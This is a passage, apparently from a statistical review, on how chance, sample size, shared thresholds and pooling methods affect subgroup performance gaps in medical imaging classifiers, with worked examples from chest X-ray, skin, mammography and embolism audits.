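A reference of 41% doesn't mean that chance caused 41% of the gap and the model caused the rest, because the two effects don't simply add. With a standard error of 8.2 points, the reference for two groups is 6.5 points. If the true gap is 20 points, the observed gap averages 20, and subtracting the reference gives 13.5. If the true gap is 5 points, the observed gap averages 7.7, and subtracting the reference gives 1.2. Lotfinia and colleagues warn that the remainder doesn't estimate the true disparity.

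A high percentage doesn't show that a model is fair, and neither does a non-significant difference. If none of the 36 AUROC gaps were real, the median percentage should be around 100% or slightly more, because a fair model's gap is below its own average about half the time. The median was 70%, which is weak evidence that some of the gaps are real, even though only one is individually significant. The evidence is weak because the abdominal CT results overlap.

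A gap well above the reference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but demographics may still not explain it. In the chest X-ray data, four of the six sources didn't record race, and the researchers placed all patients from those sources in the "Other" category. Part of the gap by race therefore reflects differences between hospitals.

Estimates of chance variation can also be too small. The first version of Lotfinia and colleagues' *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, which had a different title, treated every image as independent, although many patients had several. A later version added an adjustment for repeated images. For published chest X-ray studies, the adjustment multiplies the chance variation by 1.44 for sensitivity and 2.14 for the false-positive rate. The factor of 2.14 corresponds to a design effect of about 4.6.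 With the adjustment, 16 of 21 gaps in these two rates are significant, compared with 20 without it.

The later version also tests the standard error used for AUROC. In simulations where every group had the same true AUROC, Hanley and McNeil's formula gave a statistically significant gap in up to 31% of studies, depending on how the scores were distributed. Using a more cautious upper bound on the variance reduced that to at most 9%. But when one group's true AUROC was 0.10 lower, tests using the upper bound detected the gap only 37% of the time in a typical setting, compared with 71% for the formula.

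### Why significant gaps are exaggerated most

Audits and papers tend to draw attention to statistically significant gaps, and in small groups only very large estimates can be significant. With a standard error of 8.2 points, an estimate must be at least 1.96 × 8.2, or about 16 points, from zero to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, any significant estimate overstates its size by a factor of at least 3.2. Statisticians call this a type M (magnitude) error.

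The table keeps the standard error at 8.2 points and varies the true gap.

| True gap | Chance of significance | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 9% | 19.7 points | 3.9 times |
| 10 points | 23% | 20.8 points | 2.1 times |
| 20 points | 69% | 24.2 points | 1.2 times |
| 30 points | 96% | 30.8 points | 1.03 times |

Statistically significant estimates average nearly the same size whether the true gap is 5 or 10 points, so the size of a significant estimate is little help in telling which is closer to the truth. When the true gap is 5 points, about one significant result in 19 has the wrong sign, so the classifier appears to work better for the group on which it actually performs worse.

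Confidence intervals only partly protect against this overestimation. When the true gap is 5 points, only about 68% of the 95% intervals from test sets with a significant result contain that gap. Readers who look at intervals only for significant gaps therefore can't count on 95% coverage.

Correcting for multiple tests makes the exaggeration worse because it further raises the threshold for significance. With a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, an estimate must be at least about 22 points from zero to be significant, so any significant estimate of a true 5-point gap would exaggerate it by a factor of at least 4.5.

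A developer who finds a significant gap in a small subgroup should therefore expect it to shrink in new patients, even if the classifier hasn't changed. If the developer has tried to fix the classifier in the meantime, the fix shouldn't get credit for the whole improvement. Reporting every gap, significant or not, avoids selecting for overestimates. Partial pooling, which estimates each subgroup's performance partly from other subgroups' data, can pull extreme estimates toward the average.

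### Metrics that change with sample size

Sensitivity and specificity are unbiased within a single group, and the inflation appears only when an analyst compares groups. Some other metrics, of which expected calibration error is the best known, are already biased within one group, by an amount that depends on the group's size.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 have the condition. To calculate the expected calibration error, an analyst sorts patients into bins by score, often 15 of them, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of positives:

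expected calibration error = sum over bins of (patients in bin / all patients) × |average score − share of positives|

Taking the absolute value in each bin causes the same problem as dropping the sign of a gap. Chance moves the share of positives above the average score in some bins and below it in others, and both count as error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's scores are spread evenly over 15 bins, the measured calibration error for n patients averages roughly 1.2/√n. That is 0.012 with 10,000 patients, 0.038 with 1,000 and 0.12 with 100. A subgroup of 100 would therefore appear ten times worse calibrated than a group of 10,000, although both are perfectly calibrated.

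*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023), a study of skin images, finds that this dependence on sample size quickly fades when a model is poorly calibrated. Chance rarely reverses the direction of a large error, so it inflates the measured error only slightly, as with a true gap of 20 points. Developers now usually recalibrate their models before release, which puts them in the range where the metric is most sensitive to sample size.

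*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends using unbiased estimators or testing the same number of patients in every group. For example, if the small group had 100 patients, an analyst could repeatedly draw 100 patients from the large group and average the results. The comparison would then be fair, but neither group's result would show how well calibrated the classifier is, because both groups would have an expected calibration error of about 0.12 even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated.

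The *meval* toolbox instead offers a debiased calibration error based on squared differences. Much like the corrected variance, such estimators work by estimating how much chance adds to the squared error and subtracting it. This removes most of the bias but not the sampling error, so the result still varies far more for 100 patients than for 10,000.

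## Which differences hold up in chest X-ray, skin and other imaging datasets

Some published gaps between subgroups are too large for chance to explain. Many are in specificity, or in the false-positive rate (1 − specificity). Statistically significant gaps in AUROC are less common, partly because the precision of AUROC depends mainly on the size of the smaller class. Specificity is estimated from all the patients without the condition, who are usually most of the group.

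### Two case studies from *meval*

Sutariya and Petersen tried *meval* on two datasets and called a gap significant only if p was 0.01 or less after Holm's correction.

They trained a network on 80% of the ISIC 2020 skin lesion images to recognise malignant lesions and evaluated it on the rest. Accuracy differed significantly between groups, but no AUROC gap was significant. They attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to differences in base rates, the share of malignant lesions in each group.

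It is easy to check how much base rates can explain. If two groups have the same sensitivity and specificity,

accuracy gap = difference in base rates × (sensitivity − specificity)

The gap therefore can't exceed the difference in base rates. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 98%, accuracy is 97.3% in a group where 1% of lesions are malignant and 94.6% where 5% are. If the gap between those groups were 10 points, most of it would have to come from differences in sensitivity or specificity.

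The AUROC result is weak evidence about whether the network ranks lesions equally well in every group. About 1.8% of ISIC 2020 lesions are malignant, so a group of 500 lesions has about nine malignant ones. If the AUROC in that group is 0.85, its standard error is about 0.08.

The other case study used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV-ECHO. Sutariya and Petersen kept one X-ray per patient. They built a test set of 1,757 X-rays by drawing 35 positives for each of 11 labels in each of the five largest racial groups, or all the positives available if there were fewer than 35. They analysed the label "no finding", for which a positive is a patient without disease on the X-ray. A false positive is therefore a sick patient whom the network classifies as healthy, so low specificity means missed disease.

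Specificity differed significantly between racial groups but AUROC did not, and the AUROC test had much less power. If the groups are about equal in size, each has 35 positives and roughly 316 negatives. If specificity is 80% and AUROC is 0.85, comparing one group with the other four at the 1% level, before Holm's correction, has 80% power to detect a gap of about 9 percentage points in specificity. For AUROC, the gap must be about 0.16 to give the same power.

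### One cut-off, different operating points

The ROC curves for Black and White patients in *meval*'s chest X-ray study looked similar, but the shared cut-off put the two groups at different points on their curves. This happens when one group's scores are higher overall.

Suppose the negatives in group A have an average score of 0 and the positives an average of 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, every score is 0.5 higher. The ranking within each group is the same, so the curves are identical. With a cut-off of 1, the results are:

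| Group | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| B | 0.92 | 93% | 69% |

A cut-off of 1.5 would give group B the same sensitivity and specificity as group A. If group B had a lower AUROC, no cut-off could make the two ROC curves match.

The choice of cut-off can reverse which group looks worse. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, divided 20,770 test X-rays by how likely each finding was, based on the patient's earlier discharge summaries. For edema (fluid in the lungs), AUROC was 0.90 in the lowest-risk quarter and 0.81 in the highest-risk quarter. With about 5,200 X-rays in each quarter, the gap was significant after a Bonferroni correction for 13 findings. When each group had its own cut-off, set to give 95% specificity, sensitivity tended to be higher in the low-risk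 group. With one cut-off for everyone, sensitivity was higher in the high-risk group, whose scores were higher overall.

Two groups can have the same AUROC but different ROC curves, so a non-significant AUROC gap doesn't prove that the curves are equal. Suppose group C's negatives have the same score distribution as group A's, but its positives have a mean score of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2. Both groups then have an AUROC of 0.92, but their curves cross. At 95% specificity, sensitivity is 64% in group A and 78% in group C. At 70% specificity, it is 93% in group A and 91% in group C.

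### Race gaps within one hospital

In the later version of their study, Lotfinia and colleagues looked for this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine encoders and 13 findings. They resampled whole patients and applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Race was available for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. The table shows the median gap between the racial groups on which the models performed best and worst.

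| Patients | Metric | Median gap | Gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hospitals | AUROC | 0.059 | 0.035 | 40 |
| MIMIC-CXR | AUROC | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 |
| CheXpert | AUROC | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Both hospitals | False-positive rate | 0.210 | 0.030 | 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR | False-positive rate | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 |
| CheXpert | False-positive rate | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 |

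The racial mix differed between the two hospitals. All 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients were from MIMIC-CXR, and most Asian patients were from CheXpert. A gap between racial groups in the combined data can therefore partly reflect differences between the hospitals, which probably explains why the false-positive gap was so much smaller within each hospital. The gap within each hospital was still well above chance, and it remained significant in 88 models when the researchers compared patients of similar age with the same X-ray view at the same hospital.

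The AUROC results are harder to interpret. In MIMIC-CXR the median gap was as large as in the combined data, but the gap expected by chance was larger because there were fewer patients. The lack of significant results therefore doesn't show that differences between hospitals caused the AUROC gaps. For a typical model, a gap in MIMIC-CXR had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant even before correction.

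Shifted scores should also affect sensitivity, and there are signs that they did. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest false-positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the typical model flagged 28% of negatives and 70% of positives in the White group, but 13% and 50% in the Hispanic or Latino group. Yet no sensitivity gap by race was significant in either hospital. Most findings have far fewer positives than negatives, so the same shift is harder to detect in sensitivity than in the false-positive rate.

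Age can also explain gaps that seem to come from another attribute. Within hospitals, the false-positive rate differed significantly by type of insurance in 116 models, but in only 18 when patients were compared within the same age band. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays in the Medicare group and 28% in the Medicaid group. However, the median gap in false-positive rate fell only from 0.089 to 0.063, while the gap expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054, so some of the loss of significance comes from splitting the data into smaller groups.

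Reference labels are another possible cause. *Foundation Models Fail to Close* (2025) reports a gap of 0.071 between Black and White patients in the false-positive rate for "no finding", with a 95% interval of 0.055 to 0.088. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, but it fell by about a quarter, to 0.054, when a language model extracted the labels from the radiology reports.

### Subgroups found by an algorithm

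*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* looks for groups that demographic records may not capture. Its classifier detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from CheXpert Plus, an extended version of CheXpert. A clustering algorithm used features from a general-purpose image model and the classifier's own predictions to sort the images into 15 groups. Each group contained between 223 and 4,354 of the 22,281 test images. The researchers also tested 17 groups defined by recorded attributes, such as race, sex, X-ray view and other diagnoses.

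After a Bonferroni correction, sensitivity differed significantly in 6 of the 17 recorded groups and accuracy in 8. Among the 15 discovered groups, sensitivity differed in 7, specificity in 10 and accuracy in 11. The paper reports only one significant AUROC gap across all experiments, in discovered group A5.

The researchers fitted the clusters on 22,263 validation images, then assigned the test images to them without using the test diagnoses. Using separate data avoids the error of testing a suspicious group on the same patients who made it look suspicious.

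Another problem remains, because the classifier's predictions helped define the groups. If a group consisted of everyone the classifier flags, sensitivity would be 100% and specificity 0% by definition. A5 comes close, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. Selecting patients with high scores also lowers AUROC, because it removes the negatives that are easiest to rank. In group A of the earlier example, keeping only patients who score above 1 lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.80, with no change in the classifier. A5's AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.86 overall, is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ranks some distinct type of patient badly.

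The tests also treat every image as independent, although patients in CheXpert often have several. Lotfinia and colleagues measured how much this can matter by shuffling race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance. Tests that treated images as independent gave p below 0.05 for 21% of sensitivity gaps and 52% of false-positive gaps. Resampling patients reduced these rates to 6.5% and 5.2%.

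Allowing for correlation between images could change the conclusion about Black patients. Their 1,164 images include roughly 250 positives, judging from the published intervals. Sensitivity was 60%, compared with 47% overall, while specificity was lower (89% against 94%) and AUROC was the same, as expected from a shared cut-off. The sensitivity gap is about 4 standard errors if images are independent. Multiplying the standard error by 1.44, the typical factor that Lotfinia and colleagues found for sensitivity, reduces the gap to about 2.8 standard errors (p = 0.006), which no longer meets the Bonferroni threshold of 0.003 for 17 tests.

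The claim that only one AUROC gap was significant is also doubtful. AUROC was 0.88 ± 0.01 for patients up to 60 and 0.83 ± 0.01 for older patients, a gap of about seven standard errors. Even allowing for rounding, that gap should remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 17 groups and four metrics. The same table has at least one error, because it lists an accuracy of 80% for patients with edema alongside a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 10%. Accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity.

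### Race and breast density in mammography

Breast density varies by race and falls with age, and dense tissue makes mammograms harder to read. A classifier could therefore make more errors in one racial group because of density. Regression can separate the two, provided enough patients have each combination of attributes. A simplified model for errors is

log odds of an error = a + b₁ × (Black) + b₂ × (extremely dense) + …

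Each attribute is 1 if present and 0 if not. Raising e to the power b₁ gives an odds ratio, which is the odds of an error for Black women divided by the odds for White women with the same other attributes.

Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps*, used this method on EMBED, a mammography dataset from Emory University. The input to their classifier is a small patch cut from a mammogram. The test set had 13,390 patches from 5,404 patients, and 6,142 of the patches were positive, meaning that a radiologist had marked the area for follow-up. Few of the positives were cancers.

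| Comparison | Error | Patches in first group | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black vs White | Miss | 2,630 | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 0.25 |
| Other races vs White | Miss | 1,160 | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.050 |
| Distorted tissue structure vs none | Miss | 413 | 2.58 (1.82 to 3.64) | <0.001 |
| Black vs White | False alarm | 3,071 | 1.11 (0.91 to 1.34) | 0.31 |
| Extremely dense vs almost entirely fatty | False alarm | 256 | 3.86 (2.49 to 5.99) | <0.001 |

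The group with extremely dense breasts is the smallest in the table, but its result is among the strongest because the odds of a false alarm are almost four times as high. Ordinary logistic regression treats patches as independent, but there were about 2.5 per patient. Even if the classifier were either right on all of a patient's patches or wrong on all of them, the standard error would grow by a factor of about 1.6, and the density result would remain significant.

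The result for other races would not survive correction for multiple comparisons, because its p-value is 0.050 before correction and the two regressions contain 22 comparisons. The abstract nevertheless lists a higher risk of misses in White patients among its findings.

The comparison of Black and White patients is more informative than most non-significant results. The classifier missed about 8.2% of positive patches from White patients. Given that rate, the odds ratio's interval corresponds to a miss rate between about 6% and 9% for comparable Black patients, so a large gap is unlikely. A group with 20 positives would be too small to support that conclusion.

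Before adjustment for density and other features, the same comparison had a p-value below 0.001. Most of the change after adjustment probably comes from a faulty test rather than from those features. Woo and colleagues drew 200 bootstrap resamples and ran a t-test on the results as if each were a separate sample of patients. This shrinks the standard error by a factor of √200, or about 14, and drawing more resamples would shrink it further. The published intervals for sensitivity, 93.1% ± 1.2 for Black patients and 91.8% ± 1.3 for White patients, imply p ≈ 0.15 even without adjustment.

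Another audit has an interval that is too narrow for its sample. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports that the rate of missed cases of multiple lung nodules differed by 24.1 points between women and men, with a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 X-rays showed the finding. If these were split evenly between women and men, the interval should extend at least 12 points either side of the estimate.

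### Low scores in younger patients

Two recent benchmarks report poor results in young adults, and the numbers of positives behind them are very different.

*BenchX* (2026), which tests cancer detection models, reports "notably reduced F1 scores" at ages 20 to 40. F1 combines missed cancers and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The published percentages fit a group with 3 positives and 56 negatives. nnU-Net found all three cancers and produced nine false positives, so its F1 is 6/15, or 40%. Its sensitivity of 100% has a Wilson interval from 44% to 100%. F1 also depends on how common the disease is. It would be about 93% with the same sensitivity and specificity but 28 positives and 28 negatives.

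The other result concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models on a Multimodal Structured Clinical Benchmark* tested three image encoders on INSPECT, a dataset of CT scans from Stanford. Overall AUROC was about 0.68, but for patients aged 18 to 40 it was 0.508 with two of the encoders, hardly better than guessing. The abstract doesn't give a confidence interval or the number of positive cases for this figure.

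The dataset's composition allows an estimate of the missing confidence interval. *INSPECT* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set of 3,214 scans, 577 of them with an embolism. Patients aged 18 to 39 make up 14.4% of the test patients. If embolism were equally common at every age, they would account for 70 to 85 positives. Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives a standard error of about 0.035 and an interval from 0.44 to 0.58. With only 40 positives, the interval would run from 0.41 to 0.60. Both intervals exclude 0.68, so the low AUROC is probably not due to chance alone. However, both encoders were tested on the same patients, so the second result adds little independent evidence.

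Errors in the reference diagnoses, which a language model assigned from the radiology reports, could contribute. If embolism is rarer in young patients, a larger share of their positive labels would be wrong, which would pull AUROC towards 0.5.

Not every embolism classifier has this weakness. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 87.4% for patients under 40 (84.2% to 90.6%) and 88.0% for those aged 65 or over (86.4% to 89.7%). The width of the first interval implies about 400 positive cases among patients under 40.

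The same study's results by race show that the size of a gap is a poor guide to whether it will hold up. Sensitivity was 88.5% for White patients, 85.9% for Black patients and 83.6% for Hispanic patients. Judging from the published intervals, the 2.6-point gap between White and Black patients has a p-value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after correction for even two comparisons. The 4.9-point gap between White and Hispanic patients is almost twice as large, but its p-value is about 0.16 because the Hispanic group has only about 125 positives.

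## Ways to learn more about a small subgroup

Most subgroups have far fewer positives than the 125 or so Hispanic patients in the pulmonary embolism study. Testing more patients is the most reliable way to learn more about these subgroups, but many are needed, so analysts also try to get more information from the patients they already have.

### How many patients a precise estimate takes

To estimate a sensitivity p to within d on either side with 95% confidence, the standard error formula gives

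positives needed = p(1 − p) × (1.96/d)²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of error of 5 points requires 139 patients with the condition. If 10% of patients have the condition, the developer needs 1,390 patients from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 4% of the hospital's patients and the developer tests everyone who comes in, that takes 34,750 patients in total (1,390/0.04).

| Subgroup's share of patients | Unselected patients for ±5 points | Unselected patients for ±10 points |
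| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2,780 | 700 |
| 10% | 13,900 | 3,500 |
| 4% | 34,750 | 8,750 |
| 1% | 139,000 | 35,000 |
| 0.09% | 1.5 million | 390,000 |

The share in the last row is that of American Indian patients in MIMIC-IV-ECHO. All these figures are averages, so a sample of 1,390 patients from the subgroup will contain fewer than 139 positives about half the time. The developer would need about 1,540 patients for a 90% chance of at least 139 positives.

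Hospitals that already use a classifier can also supply test patients. A hospital that scans 5,000 people a year would see 200 from a 4% subgroup, 20 of them with the condition, so it would need about seven years to reach 139 cases. Ten such hospitals would need about eight months. They would also have to check whether the patients the classifier cleared have the condition. If doctors follow up only the flagged patients, they won't find the cases the classifier missed, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

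### Targeted recruitment

Recruiting only from the subgroup reduces 34,750 patients to 1,390. If the hospital enrols every eligible member of the subgroup, or a random sample of them, the subgroup's results describe the same population as before. The overall results don't, because the subgroup now has too much weight. Suppose sensitivity is 80% in the subgroup and 90% in everyone else, and the subgroup supplies half the positives in the test set but 4% of those in the hospital. The test set's overall sensitivity is 85%. Weighting each group by its share of the hospital's positives corrects this:

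0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 90% = 89.6%

Weighting can't correct for recruiting the extra patients from a different source. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of severe cases and 70% of early ones, regardless of the patient's race. If 80% of cases among hospital patients are severe, the classifier's sensitivity for them is 90%. If the developer finds extra Black patients through a community screening day, where only 40% of cases are severe, the classifier's sensitivity for them is 80%. The 10-point gap would come entirely from how the patients were recruited. The developer could avoid it by recruiting everyone through the same route, or by comparing patients with equally severe disease.

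Few developers can afford targeted recruitment for every subgroup, so it makes sense to start with subgroups where there is a biological or social reason to expect a difference, and to involve people from those groups in planning the study.

### Balanced test sets

A balanced test set has similar numbers of patients from each group. When two groups have about the same sensitivity, splitting a fixed number of positive cases evenly between them gives the most precise comparison. With 420 positive cases and a sensitivity of 85%, the standard error of the gap in sensitivity is 8.2 points if the cases are split 400 to 20, and 3.5 points if they are split evenly. The even split widens the larger group's confidence interval only from about ±3.5 to ±4.8 points.

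Some developers also fix the number of positives and negatives so that experts have fewer scans to read. They might draw 139 of each from an archive instead of having experts read all 1,390 scans. The archive still has to contain 139 positives from the subgroup, and someone has to know roughly which scans those are. If the selection is random within each diagnosis, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC can be interpreted as usual, but metrics that depend on prevalence change. For a classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity, 50% of flagged patients have the condition when prevalence is 10%, compared with 90% in a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

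Balancing can also make a test set harder. In the *meval* chest X-ray study, the network's AUROC, averaged over labels, was 0.84 on the validation set and 0.79 on the balanced test set. Sutariya and Petersen expected a drop because they had built the test set to be diverse and challenging. They also used the validation set to decide when to stop training, which may explain part of the drop. The 0.79 isn't an estimate of how well the network would do on the hospital's usual patients.

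### Pooling patients across hospitals

Some groups are too small for any one hospital to study. Pooling data from several hospitals helps, but the total can still be tiny. MIMIC-IV-ECHO has 4 American Indian patients, Stanford's larger EchoNet-LVH cohort has 32, and each Cedars-Sinai cohort has 4. Combining the first two with one Cedars-Sinai cohort gives 40 patients, or about 4 positives for a condition with a prevalence of 10%.

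A pooled estimate describes an average over several hospitals, which is usually closer to what a developer wants to know than a result from one. But a classifier may work better in some hospitals than in others, and this adds to the uncertainty. If the true sensitivities have a standard deviation of τ across hospitals, and H hospitals supply n positives in equal numbers,

standard error = √(τ²/H + p(1 − p)/n)

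With 139 positives, a sensitivity of 90% and a τ of 5 points, the interval extends about 7.5 points each way if the data come from three hospitals and about 5.9 points if they come from ten. It would extend about 5 points if τ were zero.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in none of the hospitals. Suppose sensitivity is 95% for everyone at hospital A and 80% for everyone at hospital B. If 20% of a subgroup's positive cases come from A and 80% from B, and the proportions are reversed for everyone else, pooled sensitivity is 83% for the subgroup and 92% for everyone else. Analysts can avoid this by calculating the gap within each hospital and then averaging the gaps, provided each hospital has enough patients from both groups.

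In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for companies seeking to sell AI-enabled medical devices in the United States, the FDA advises against relying on a single site to show that test data represent the intended patients. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data.

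### Partial pooling

When more patients aren't available, an analyst can borrow information from other groups. Partial pooling moves each group's observed result towards the average of all groups, and moves it further when the group is small:

pooled estimate = average + w × (observed result − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of true performance between groups, and σ² is the sampling variance of the group's own result. The weight w is close to 1 when the group has many patients and close to 0 when it has few.

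The earlier example had five groups of 20 positives with observed sensitivities of 95%, 90%, 90%, 80% and 70%. Their average was 85%, the corrected variance between groups was 40 and the average sampling variance was 60. The weight is therefore 40/(40 + 60), or 0.4, and the pooled estimates are 89%, 87%, 87%, 83% and 79%. The gap between the best and worst groups shrinks from 25 points to 10.

The next table keeps the average and τ² fixed and varies the size of the group, with σ² equal to 1,200 divided by the number of positives.

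| Positives flagged | Observed sensitivity | Weight on own data | Pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 12% | 81% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 40% | 79% |
| 280 of 400 | 70% | 93% | 71% |

The group with the worst observed result ends up with the best estimate, because four patients hardly count against the other groups' data.

The pooled estimates also appear much more precise. If the groups' true sensitivities are normally distributed, the standard error becomes √(w × σ²), which gives an interval of 69% to 93% for the group with four positives, compared with Wilson's interval of 15% to 85% for 2 out of 4. Most of the extra precision comes from assuming that the group resembles the others and that the analyst knows how much groups vary.

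Five groups are too few to estimate precisely how much true sensitivity varies between groups. With an observed variance of 100, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of true sensitivity runs from 0 to about 28 points. At the lower end, every group's pooled estimate would be 85%. At the upper end, the estimate for the group with 14 of 20 flagged would be 71%, close to its observed 70%. Empirical Bayes ignores this uncertainty because it uses a single value of τ² estimated from the data. A fully Bayesian model averages over the plausible values, and its intervals are usually wider.

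### Structured regression

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, developed a method that lets groups borrow from others with the same attributes. Older Hispanic women, for example, can borrow from other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. The method works as follows:

1. Calculate the metric separately in each group.
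2. Describe each group by its race, age band and sex, by an indicator for that exact combination, and by averages of other variables such as previous hospital visits.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the groups' results from these features, with more weight on the more precise results.
4. Penalise large coefficients, so that a feature affects the predictions only if the data support it strongly enough.
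5. Use each group's prediction as its estimate.

The regression chooses coefficients to minimise

sum over groups of (prediction − observed result)²/σ² + λ × sum of |coefficients|

If λ is zero, the predictions equal the observed results. If it is very large, every group gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression to part of the data and checks it on the rest.

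The researchers tested the method on hospital records of patients with diabetes, not on images. A simple model predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers divided the patients into 32 groups, using four racial groups, four age bands and two sexes. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so they knew the model's true performance in each group. They then drew samples of 5,000. In one sample, 8 groups had fewer than 10 observations, nearly half had fewer than 25, and only 6 patients were Hispanic women over 80.

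Across 20 samples and six metrics, structured regression was substantially more accurate than analysing each group separately, and the improvement was largest in groups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler forms of partial pooling, empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator, did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from pooling itself rather than from the particular method. Structured regression tended to be best in the small groups, and empirical Bayes was marginally better in the large ones.

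The confidence intervals improved much less. Those from structured regression had close to the intended coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. A 20% reduction is equivalent to having about 56% more patients, or nine or ten instead of six. Coverage was averaged over all 32 groups, so it could be lower in the groups that differ most from the rest.

An analyst can also borrow only the variance from other groups. Herlihy and colleagues' standard intervals used each group's own estimate but calculated the sampling variance from all groups together. These intervals had close to the intended coverage, while intervals that used only the group's own data, including percentile bootstrap intervals, contained the true value much too rarely. Borrowing the variance avoids zero-width intervals without moving the estimate, but it assumes that a single patient's result varies about as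 much in every group.

### Whether borrowing hides the gap

Partial pooling pulls each group's estimate towards those of the other groups, so it shrinks the differences an audit looks for. Herlihy and colleagues saw this in speech recognition data, where Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest. Structured regression moved the estimates for both groups towards the middle. The estimates moved further when the analysis counted 105 speakers instead of 4,282 recordings, because the groups were then smaller.

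The table shows when this does more harm than good. It gives the typical (root mean square) error in percentage points for a group with 20 positives, when the average is 85% and the weight is 0.4.

| True sensitivity in the group | Observed result | Pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| 60% | 11.0 | 15.6 |

With these numbers, pooling helps if the group's true sensitivity is no more than about 16 points below the average or 8 points above it. Outside that range, the pooled estimate is typically further from the truth than the observed result. Pooling can therefore improve estimates on average but worsen the estimate for the group with the most serious problem.

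Defenders of pooling can reply that observed results mislead too, since extreme results in small groups tend to exaggerate the gap. Pooling also doesn't hide a gap permanently, because the weight on a group's own data approaches 1 as the group grows. Structured regression includes an indicator for each exact combination of attributes so that a real difference can eventually show.

The case for pooling is convincing when a group has a few dozen positives and no particular reason to differ from the others. It is much weaker for a group with four positives, where 88% of the weight is on the overall average. A pooled estimate of 81% for that group is a reasonable guess, but it is hardly evidence that the classifier works there, because so little of the information comes from the group itself. Pooling is also a poor choice when there is a specific reason to expect a difference. If a skin classifier's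 training images came almost entirely from light-skinned patients, its results in those patients are a poor guide to how it works on dark skin. Publishing the observed counts next to the pooled estimate lets readers see how much the estimate depends on other groups.

The same objection applies to using patients without a reference diagnosis. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes a method that uses the scores of several classifiers to estimate each patient's probability of having the condition, then uses those probabilities in place of the missing diagnoses. For classifiers predicting critical outcomes from hospital records, the method reduced the error in subgroup performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using only labelled patients. However, if every classifier gives low scores to sick patients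 from one group, the estimated probabilities may be too low as well, and the missed cases will look like healthy patients.

### Merging groups and leaving groups out

Many analysts combine small groups into a larger category such as "Other". Suppose a classifier flags 6 of 10 positives in group A and 29 of 30 in group B.

| Group | Positives flagged | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
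| A | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| B | 29 of 30 | 97% | 83% to 99% |
| A and B merged | 35 of 40 | 87.5% | 74% to 95% |

The merged interval is much narrower than group A's, but it doesn't describe group A. Its lower limit is above A's observed sensitivity. The merged sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. At a hospital with 30 positives from A and 10 from B, the same group sensitivities would give a merged sensitivity of 69%.

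Merging subgroups is easier to defend when they have something relevant in common and when the analyst also publishes the separate counts. A catch-all category has no such justification, and may even include patients whose race nobody recorded, as in Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray data.

Small age groups exist only because someone divided patients into bands, so the analyst can often avoid them by regressing the classifier's errors on age in years. The regression uses all the patients, so it can estimate performance at age 85 partly from patients aged 75. This is also a form of borrowing, and it assumes that performance changes gradually with age.

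Instead of merging small groups, an analyst can leave out those below a minimum size, as *meval* allows. In the diabetes sample, a minimum of 10 would remove 8 of the 32 groups, and a minimum of 25 would remove nearly half. The remaining results would be more reliable, but the table would cover fewer of the groups most likely to lack evidence. Herlihy and colleagues warn that both merging and exclusion can conceal harm to people in small groups. Any minimum should apply to the number of positives for sensitivity and the number of negatives for specificity. The table should name every excluded group and give its size, so readers can see that nobody assessed it.

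### Publishing results from very small groups

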